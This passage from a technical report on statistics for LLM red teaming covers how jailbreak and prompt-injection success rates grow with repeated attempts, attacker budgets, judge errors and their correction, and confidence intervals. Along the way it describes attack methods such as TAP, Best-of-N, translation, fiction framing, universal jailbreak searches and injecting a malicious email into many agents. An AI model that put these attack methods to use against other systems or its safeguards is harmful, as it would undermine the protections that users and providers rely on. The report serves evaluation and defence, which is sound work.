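The 71% from the beginning of this section is correct for an attacker who picks a goal and a method at random for every attempt and only wants at least one success somewhere. For this attacker, the average chance is the right number to use. Feng and colleagues derive this as a special case. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, fifteen attempts produce at least one success 76% of the time if a new goal is drawn for each attempt, but 48% of the time if all fifteen are at one randomly drawn goal. The first figure applies to someone who wants any embarrassing screenshot, and the second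 to someone who wants the answer to one particular request.

### Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

SABER and the simple formula both assume that attempts at the same goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is roughly true when the attacker randomly changes the spelling of a request. It is not true of a person who studies each refusal and changes tactics, or of a program that rewrites its attack in response to the last reply. Their chances may rise as they learn what works, or fall because they run out of ideas or the provider suspends the account. For such attackers, as with the counting formula, the tester has to use the attempts in their actual order.

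Results for fixed and adaptive attacks can therefore look inconsistent even when both are correct. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PIPETTE, a method for training AI agents to resist prompt injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks.

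The two figures come from different tasks and different attacks, so they don't show how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. If every try on every task had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the expected success rate after 250 tries would be 71%, far higher than the adaptive attackers achieved. This gap doesn't show that adaptation weakened the attacks, because the prediction would also be too high if a few tasks accounted for most successes. To measure what adaptation adds, the tester would have to give both kinds of attacker the same tasks and the same number of tries.

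The number of turns allowed within each attempt is a separate limit, and it also matters. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same 15 models differently.

### Plain repetition as the baseline

Repeated attempts raise the success rate of attacks, and also of requests sent with no attack method. To measure this effect, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from the large jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues, unchanged. They drew 50 responses per request at a high randomness setting (a "temperature" of 2.0). At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

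The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. Those scores were also based on roughly 50 tries per request, but the study's baseline used only one response to each plain request. Much of a jailbreak's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the extra tries.

The comparison with 88% is approximate because Chouldechova and colleagues did not have exactly the same judge. The requests were also a weak test, since many, such as the political ones, were not clearly forbidden, and Chu and colleagues had reported that the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on a single try. Still, a rise from about 31% to 83% is large, and it required no skill from the attacker.

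The randomness setting affects ASR@49 because it changes how the chances of success are spread across requests. In the rerun with 49 settings, more randomness lowered the chance for many requests and raised others slightly above zero, while the average mostly stayed the same. Suppose two requests have chances of 40% and 0% per try. Forty-nine tries will almost certainly succeed on the first request and never on the second, so the expected ASR@49 is 50%. If the chances change to 39% and 1%, the average is still 20%, but the second request now has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries, and the expected ASR@49 rises to 69%.

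A temperature of 2.0 is unusual in practice, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. None succeeded with one response each, and half succeeded with 100 responses each, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The result depends heavily on the judge. Two cruder judges gave 80% and 100%, and one researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%.

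Both experiments used a model from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but repeating the unchanged request is a useful baseline for any model. Researchers who give a new attack 50 tries should also give the unchanged request 50 tries, with the same settings and judge. If the attack succeeds within 50 tries on 88% of requests and repetition alone succeeds on 83%, the attack has added about five percentage points.

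### Comparing attack methods on the same budget

The same reasoning applies to comparing two attack methods, such as DeepInception and rewriting, whose ranking reversed in Nguyen and colleagues' work. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) set a common limit for 11 attack methods and recorded their success rates at every point up to it.

Their unit is the target call, which is one reply from the system under attack. A single batched request that returns ten replies counts as ten calls. The test stops at the first success, and ASR@B is the share of goals reached within B calls. For attacks that send single messages, ASR@B is the same as this report's ASR@K if each reply counts as an attempt.

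He and colleagues give three reasons for choosing calls to the model as the unit. Every attack that works from outside a model has to call it, whereas only some attacks use a second model to write prompts. Providers restrict calls through quotas, rate limits and account suspensions, so calls are scarce for a real attacker. Anyone can also count calls. Other researchers have proposed measuring total computation instead, but outsiders can only estimate that for a closed model.

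The rates below are for two of the 11 methods, tested with the same budget on 200 HarmBench requests. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a language model write and refine its prompts. Best-of-N makes random changes to the text of the request and needs no second model.

| Target | Calls allowed per goal | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
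| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85.0% | 54.5% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP leads by 17 points at five calls. At 100 calls it trails by nine requests out of 200, a less convincing difference. On the other two targets, the gaps at 100 calls are large, but TAP leads on one and trails on the other. Neither method is stronger in general, and a table with one budget and one target would not have shown this.

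Some attacks also stop improving because they run out of new prompts. If the target's replies involve no randomness, a method with eight fixed templates gains nothing after eight calls, since resending a template would get the same reply. He and colleagues report the success rate of such a method at eight calls and treat it as unchanged up to 100. That is fair to the method as published, although an attacker could then try something else.

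Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in total effort. TAP also calls a second model, and He and colleagues record those calls separately. Calls to the target matter most for an attacker whom the provider will soon suspend, but the effort of writing prompts may matter more for one who has a copy of the model on a private computer.

### How developers and Gray Swan report repeated attempts

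Anthropic has published prompt-injection results for one attempt and for several. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary account, Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% attack success rate for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 on a benchmark from Gray Swan. The same comparison gives these rates within 15 attempts for other models:

- Claude Mythos 5: 2.6%
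- Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5%
- Claude Sonnet 5: 5.9%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%

The benchmark had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Two per cent of 28 scenarios is about half a scenario, so the figure can't be a count of scenarios where an attack succeeded. It is presumably an average of estimated probabilities, like those from the counting formula. These figures can't be treated as a continuation of the table for Claude Opus 4.5 above, because the attacks and scenarios may differ.

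In 2026, VentureBeat compared the published safety material of four companies, and a buyer could not have used that material to draw curves for all four showing how attack success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported one evaluation, which used known attacks on connectors (links between a model and outside services). Google published no prompt-injection result for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used a public set of 97 agent tasks.

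Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that opened in December 2026, covers more models under common conditions. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and many of its attacks come from public competitions in the company's "Arena". Gray Swan also privately evaluates models for AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch announcement that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control, and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia.

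iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the prompt-injection results within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. The tracker uses other units elsewhere, so its percentages are not all comparable.

| Part of the tracker | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3% |
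| Chemical misuse safeguards | Success within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% |
| Arena challenge, November 2026 | Successes per attempt | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 11.4% |

The 1.4% and 2.3% rates can't be compared directly, because the first allows the attacker one attempt and the second allows fifteen. A 1.4% rate for one attempt would rise to about 19% within 15 if attempts were independent, but would stay at 1.4% if retrying never helped. The benchmarks also test different behaviour, so the rates would not be interchangeable even if both allowed the same number of attempts. iAfrica also reports that the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a one-attempt rate can't show.

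In the Arena, Gray Swan counts each user message, which this report calls a turn, as an attempt. A conversation of ten messages with one success would therefore have a success rate of 10%, but counting by conversation would make it 100%. One set of Arena figures, for 26 models, has 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%.

Attackers can break every agent in a long contest even if only a small share of their attempts succeed. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, about 3.4%, from a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute. The challenge covered 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours, so each pairing of model and behaviour received about 1,860 attempts on average. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes Arena tests of 50 agents in which about one chat in 25 led to a violation and attackers broke every agent.

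### Choosing K from what an attacker can afford

The success rate within 15 attempts is informative if a real attacker would make about 15 attempts. Money, time and the provider's tolerance all limit how many an attacker can make.

Suppose an attacker has $50 to spend on one goal, each attempt costs five cents, and the provider suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests. If a new account costs $5, every 20 attempts cost $6, and the $50 covers eight accounts, or 160 attempts. ASR@160 therefore describes this attacker much better than ASR@1000, which would fit only if accounts were free. If the same $50 has to cover 40 goals, the attacker gets only four attempts at each. If the attacker can download the model and run it privately, the provider can't suspend them, and thousands of attempts per goal become realistic.

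SABER can also estimate how many attempts it would take to reach a given share of goals. In three of Feng and colleagues' tests, reaching 95% of goals actually took 484, 320 and 223 attempts per goal. Using data from 200 attempts per goal, SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197. An error of up to 19% is tolerable when the decision is whether an attacker could make hundreds of attempts or only ten.

Some attackers spend most of their budget finding one attack and then reuse it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The search cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI reports their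 cost as above $14,200.

After a successful search, most further requests in that domain need only one or two attempts. A separate budget for each goal would not reflect this, because the attacker pays for the search once and spreads the cost over later requests. The $14,200 figure is specific to FAR.AI's search, which combined publicly documented techniques. An attacker with a new technique might pay less.

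Prompt injection needs a different calculation because the attacker can target many victims once each instead of retrying one. Suppose someone sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people's AI agents. At 0.2% per attempt, the rate reported for Claude Opus 5, about 20 agents would follow the hidden instructions. This estimate assumes that the benchmark's attacks and scenarios resemble the real ones. ASR@15 would matter to a company that expects 15 such emails aimed at the same agent.

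## How errors in judging success distort the rate

The rates in the invented exercise are calculated from 600 verdicts, 48 successes and 552 failures. Mistakes by the judge would distort these rates, some much more than others.

### People, keyword rules and models as judges

The simplest automatic judge is a keyword rule that counts a success if the response contains no phrase such as "I cannot help". It costs almost nothing to run, but it only detects the absence of a familiar refusal. A model judge reads the request and the response and applies written criteria, so it can recognise an unusual refusal or a useless answer. People can do this too, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use them to check the automatic judges.

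*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses.

| | Keyword rule | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 62% | 92% |
| Real successes missed | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Harmless responses counted as successes | 53.2% | 4.8% |

These percentages fit a sample of 38 real successes and 62 failures. Both judges missed five successes, but the keyword rule counted 33 harmless responses as successes, while GPT-4 counted only three.

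Model judges can also be worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests four of them on 596 responses. Its published scores imply that the human majority found about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. Readers can also use the scores to calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Real successes caught | Harmless responses counted | Reported success rate |
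|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The responses are the same in every row. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, so the table is weak evidence about larger ones, but it shows that readers can infer little about accuracy from the phrase "judged by a language model". Some models refuse to process harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses an "uncensored" model as its judge to reduce refusals.

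Human judges' verdicts depend on the written standard they apply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. The evaluator in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) measures how much useful information a response gives. The difference matters because the StrongREJECT paper found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A confident but useless answer can be a success by the first standard and a failure by the second. The "true" success rate is therefore the rate that a perfect judge would find under one stated standard.

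### How two kinds of error combine

Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it counts by mistake. Out of 1,000 responses, 1,000 × a are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × 1,000 × a of them. It also counts FPR × 1,000 × (1 − a) of the rest. Dividing by 1,000 gives the expected attack success rate:

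expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. Both systems in their example have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |
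| System B | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

The judge leans towards "success" on system A and towards "failure" on system B. A report that gives only its accuracy would hide this.

Judges' error rates differ between target systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreaking paper in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently mistook a safe response characteristic of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. For example, a string of odd characters may confuse the target into producing nonsense, which some judges count as success.

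A judge's errors can make the measured rate too high or too low, depending on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%, the point is about 29%, so a test of a well-defended system would usually overstate the rate.

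The FPR matters most when successes are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, and the arithmetic is the same for attacks. If the true rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% gives a measured rate of 2.9%. Reducing the TPR to 50% would lower the measured rate to 2.5%, while halving the FPR would lower it to 1.9%.

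### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for a gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which both equal 50%. The correction requires a TPR above the FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing.

The correction also requires the right error rates for each system. If a tester measured them only on system A and applied them to system B, the estimate for B would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 27%. The correction would then make the comparison worse, widening the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

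Researchers disagree about how safe it is to reuse a judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of successes and failures changes, provided the error rates depend only on whether a response is a real success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they also depend on which model wrote the response. In these tests, which used quiz answers, one judge's TPR minus FPR on biology questions was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Reusing error rates across the models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Fiedler's caution seems the better default in red teaming, where systems refuse in different ways and attacks distort the output.

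Small values of TPR − FPR make the corrected estimate less reliable even without reuse, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. As Fiedler notes, the variance of the estimate grows with 1 / (TPR − FPR)², and earlier work in epidemiology found that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth on average than the raw one.

When the success rate is low, the corrected rate is also sensitive to small changes in the judge's FPR. Suppose the judge in the invented exercise had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4%. The 8% per-attempt rate would become (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.86, or 4.7%. With an FPR of 8%, the corrected rate would be zero, and with 10% it would be negative, which is impossible.

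The tester therefore needs to know the FPR precisely. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the hand-labelled sample. If the tester had estimated the error rates from 100 real successes and 100 harmless responses, the 95% interval around 4.7% would run from zero to nearly 10%, even assuming all 600 attempts were independent. Almost three quarters of the variance would come from the harmless sample and less than 1% from the sample of real successes. Using 400 harmless responses instead of 100 would shrink the margin of error from about 5 percentage points to 3.3.

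A judge that misses most successes can make the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge reported a 10% defect rate, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false positive rate. If it reported zero, correcting for its error rates could not recover the true rate, and only independent human checks could put a limit on it.

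Given these weaknesses, it is sensible to print both the raw rate and the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this. Software confirms some violations mechanically, and a model judge reviews the remaining cases. The main result uses the judge's raw verdicts, and the corrected rate is a check on how much judge error could matter. The correction applies only to the cases that the software could not settle.

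### False positives multiply with repeated attempts

An FPR of 2% adds at most two percentage points to a per-attempt success rate. ASR@K is far more sensitive because one mistaken verdict is enough to count a goal as reached. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K harmless responses is 1 − (1 − FPR)^K. For 15 responses and an FPR of 2%, that is 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. A team that made 15 attempts at each of 40 goals would therefore expect to record about ten goals as reached, even if the system never produced anything harmful.

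The team in the invented exercise reached 14 of its 40 goals, with 15 attempts at each. Suppose its judge caught every real success but had an FPR of 2%. The correction lowers the per-attempt rate only from 8% to about 6%. For goals, the relevant FPR is 26%, and the same correction gives (0.35 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 12%, which is roughly five goals instead of 14.

This calculation assumes that the errors fall at random. If the judge misreads every response to certain goals and none to the others, an average FPR of 2% affects only 2% of the goals, or about one goal in a set of 40. A tester can't tell from the FPR alone whether one goal or ten will be wrongly counted as achieved, and has to look at where the errors fall.

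Missed successes usually matter less with repeated attempts. A judge that catches 65% of real successes has a 96% chance of catching at least one of three, if its errors are independent. The judge is therefore more likely to inflate a high ASR@K from a long search than a per-attempt rate.

Schwinn and colleagues ran the Best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 tries per request. Even if only one in 1,000 harmless responses were wrongly judged a success, at least one false success would be practically certain over so many tries. Of the attacks they compared on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judging errors and the lowest after it.

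Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of claimed successes that are real. This removes false successes but does not restore missed ones. They also recommend collecting several claimed successes per goal. If only one claimed success in five is real, a tool that stops at the first has a 20% chance of finding a real one. With five independent claims, the chance of at least one real success is 67%.

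Some attacks make the problem worse by using the judge's scores to choose their next prompt. They may find prompts that get harmless responses the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Using a separate judge for the final count reduces this risk, provided it doesn't make the same errors as the first.

Schwinn and colleagues concluded from 6,642 human labels that the judges they tested performed only slightly better than chance. That conclusion does not cover ordinary red-team logs, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The results are best read as a test on difficult cases, which are the ones that matter when checking whether a claimed success is real. The paper gives the split as 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the counts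 imply the reverse percentages.

### One attack with 144 successes or four

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They ran eight attack methods with 50 harmful requests against three older open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), or 150 request-model pairs per attack. The judges were a keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a Qwen3 30B model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions and checked whether an answer was specific and convincing.

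| Attack method | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 144 of 150 | 94 of 150 | 4 of 150 |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 99 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 56 of 150 |
| Persuasion | 93 of 150 | 10 of 150 | 79 of 150 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and the lowest under Qwen3. The judges can't be ordered from lenient to strict, because the classifier counted far more translation attempts as successes than Qwen3 did, but far fewer fiction attempts.

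To find out which method was right, the researchers read the 50 final responses that the classifier had received from Vicuna under the translation attack. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those were just translations. The keyword rule had counted all 50 as successes.

This supports the low figure for translation on one model, but it doesn't validate Qwen3 as a judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare Qwen3's verdicts with independent human labels, and Qwen3 also helped produce two of the attacks, including persuasion. When an attack produced several responses per request, the classifier received only the one chosen by a separate scoring model, while Qwen3 scored them all and the highest score counted. Part of the gap between 94 and 4 may therefore come from how the classifier's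 response was selected.

### Replacing the judges in a scanner

The same problem affects the tools that companies use. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined garak, a scanner whose built-in judges are mostly keyword and pattern rules. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then used a general-purpose model, Grok 4.1, to judge each response again.

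The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. Disagreement was highest, at 97%, in the category called "misleading". Differences this large suggest that the judges applied different definitions of success, as well as making ordinary mistakes.

To find out which verdicts were better, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok 4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The paper describes this as raising accuracy from 72% to 89%, but both percentages measure agreement with another model. The improvement comes from replacing the built-in judges with Grok 4.1, while GPT-5.2 only supplies the reference verdicts.

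For comparison with human judgement, one of the researchers labelled a sample of 200 responses. GPT-5.2 matched those labels 93% of the time, with ten false successes and four missed ones. One person's labels are a weak reference standard, but a 17-point difference is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, especially since two other model judges also outperformed the built-in rules overall.

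The built-in rules did better than Grok 4.1 in four of the 22 categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data. Rules can work well when success means producing a particular string. Erez and colleagues got the best overall agreement, 89.9%, by replacing the judges in 17 categories and keeping the rest. Replacing every judge gave 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, so accuracy is a stronger reason than cost to keep some of the rules.

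### Judging the same response several times

Monteuuis and colleagues dealt with randomness in a model judge's verdicts by counting a success only if all of up to ten verdicts were "harmful". This rule removes chance false positives, but it also discards real successes. Suppose a judge recognises a real success 90% of the time and its errors are independent. All ten verdicts would be correct only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. Requiring only a majority of three verdicts would raise the true positive rate from 90% to 97% and reduce a false positive rate of 5% to 0.7%.

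Neither rule helps if the judge makes the same mistake every time. A keyword rule, for example, would accept Vicuna's translated requests on every reading. Using several different judges may not help either, since Schwinn and colleagues found types of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Monteuuis and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how the judge's temperature, its randomness setting, affects the success rate. In the introduction, they say that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the rate based on a single verdict by up to 54 percentage points. In the results, they report that the rate falls by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, when ten verdicts must be unanimous. A fall is expected under that rule, because a more random judge is more likely to break unanimity.

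The size of the effect is also uncertain. The results section refers to an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. The appendix instead calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts, each run five times. If the set had ten prompts, the intervals should be about ten times as wide. The finding that a random judge gives unstable rates is plausible on other grounds, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

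A more basic objection is that requiring an attack to succeed every time can hide failures that matter even when they are rare. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a poison once in 100 tries, there is a 95% chance that none of five reruns will produce them, and the report would then omit a real failure.

The objection applies to repeating the attack, not to judging the saved response again. The response doesn't change, so a second judgement only checks whether the first verdict was right. A tester can therefore strictly confirm each success without requiring the attack to work twice. How often the attack works again belongs in a separate column.

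### Checking the judge by hand

A tester can measure the judge's errors on the log itself, without borrowing figures from another study:

1. Write down what counts as success, including how to treat partial answers and answers that comply but would not work.
2. For each combination of system and attack method, draw responses at random from both the claimed successes and the claimed failures. Labelling only the claimed successes reveals the judge's precision but not how many successes it missed.
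3. Have people label the responses without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the method. A second reader should label some of them too, to show how often people disagree.
4. Scale the errors up to the full log, and report the TPR and FPR with the number of labels behind each.
5. Recount the goals, using only confirmed successes.

In the invented exercise, the team could read all 48 claimed successes and a random quarter (138) of the 552 claimed failures. Suppose they confirm 30 of the 48 and find two real successes among the 138. That suggests about eight real successes among all the claimed failures, and so about 38 in the whole log. The true per-attempt rate would then be about 6.3% instead of 8%, with a TPR of 30/38 (79%) and an FPR of 18/562 (3.2%). The estimate of eight missed successes is the least certain number in the calculation because it rests on only two responses.

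Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. This is harder with small logs. Method A had only six claimed successes, too few to estimate a useful TPR for that method, but the team can still read all six and report how many were real.

Reading all the claimed successes is especially useful for ASR@K. If the 30 confirmed successes covered only eight of the 14 goals, the share of goals reached would fall from 35% to 20%. The team could then look for successes the judge missed by reading more of the rejected responses for the other 32 goals, starting with those the judge scored closest to a success.

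## Small samples, zero results and attempts that are not independent

Even with a perfect judge, the result of an exercise depends partly on luck. The team in the invented exercise reached 14 of its 40 goals, and it might have reached 11 or 18 with 40 other goals of the same kind. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, but calculating it requires knowing how many independent results the log contains.

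### What a 95% interval claims

If a team repeated its exercise many times with fresh goals and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval. A Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how plausible each rate was beforehand, can be read that way. For 14 goals out of 40, the two kinds of interval are nearly the same if every rate was assumed equally plausible beforehand, so the misreading does little harm here.

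The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent results. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal curve.

This approximation fails near 0% and 100%. If the attacker reaches no goals, p and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the true rate is zero. With 40 goals, the lower limit is negative if the attacker reaches one, two or three. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 results contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

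They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, and it judges "surprising" by the spread that each candidate rate would produce. The formula, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 40, this is (0.398 ± 0.155) / 1.096, or about 22% to 50%.

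| Goals reached | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 40 | 20% to 50% | 22% to 50% |
| 4 of 40 | 1% to 19% | 4% to 23% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9% |

Anyone who copies the formula should check it against a known example. Monteuuis and colleagues print a version that divides the square-root term by 1 + z²/n twice. The extra division makes almost no difference with thousands of results, but it would make the interval for 14 out of 40 about 9% too narrow.

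Small samples are common in published work. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual sets of jailbreak requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. Even with 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%, and the interval for a single category with ten goals is much wider.

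### When no attempt succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher value would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

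| Attempts, none successful | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |

The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. Wilson's interval splits that risk between both ends, so its upper limit for 0 out of 40 is 9% rather than 7.5%.

Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If no request produces harmful output, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 requests 59% of the time, and reducing its chance of passing below 5% would take 2,995 requests. Kaur recommends publishing the upper limit instead of stating only that no harmful output appeared.

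The limit applies only to attempts drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose 1,000 requests in Base64 all fail. If the attempts are independent, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar Base64 requests would succeed. But it has learned nothing about whether an attacker who uses a long conversation would succeed. Kaur shows mathematically that the system's failures could all lie in a group of requests that the test almost never draws but that makes up most of what the system receives in use.

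Kaur also measured how far two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average text-similarity score of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. The comparison is with ordinary use, which attack benchmarks aren't meant to resemble. Researchers would need a large public collection of attack traffic to find out how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

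The rule also requires independent attempts. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A new trial begins when someone starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. The exact formula gives an upper limit on the success rate of 95% after one unsuccessful campaign, which is practically no information, and 26% after ten separate ones. Treating the expert's 100 messages as independent would have given 3%. Even the correct limit is reassuring only if the attempts could have found a weakness.

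### Why 600 attempts can be worth about 115

For the invented team's per-attempt rate of 8% (48 out of 600), Wilson's formula gives an interval of 6.1% to 10.4%. This is too narrow, because the 600 attempts cover only 40 goals, and attempts at the same goal tend to have similar results. If one attempt at an easy goal succeeds, another probably will too, so the fifteenth attempt at that goal adds less information than a first attempt at a new one.

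Statisticians call results that resemble each other in this way a cluster. To calculate the effect on the interval, let m be the number of attempts per goal and r the correlation between two attempts at the same goal. A single attempt has variance v = p(1 − p).

1. If the attempts were independent, the number of successes at one goal would have a variance of mv.
2. Correlation adds rv for every ordered pair of different attempts. There are m(m − 1) such pairs, so the variance becomes mv + m(m − 1)rv, which equals mv × (1 + (m − 1)r).
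3. Results for different goals are still independent, so their variances add up, and the variance of the overall rate grows by the same factor.

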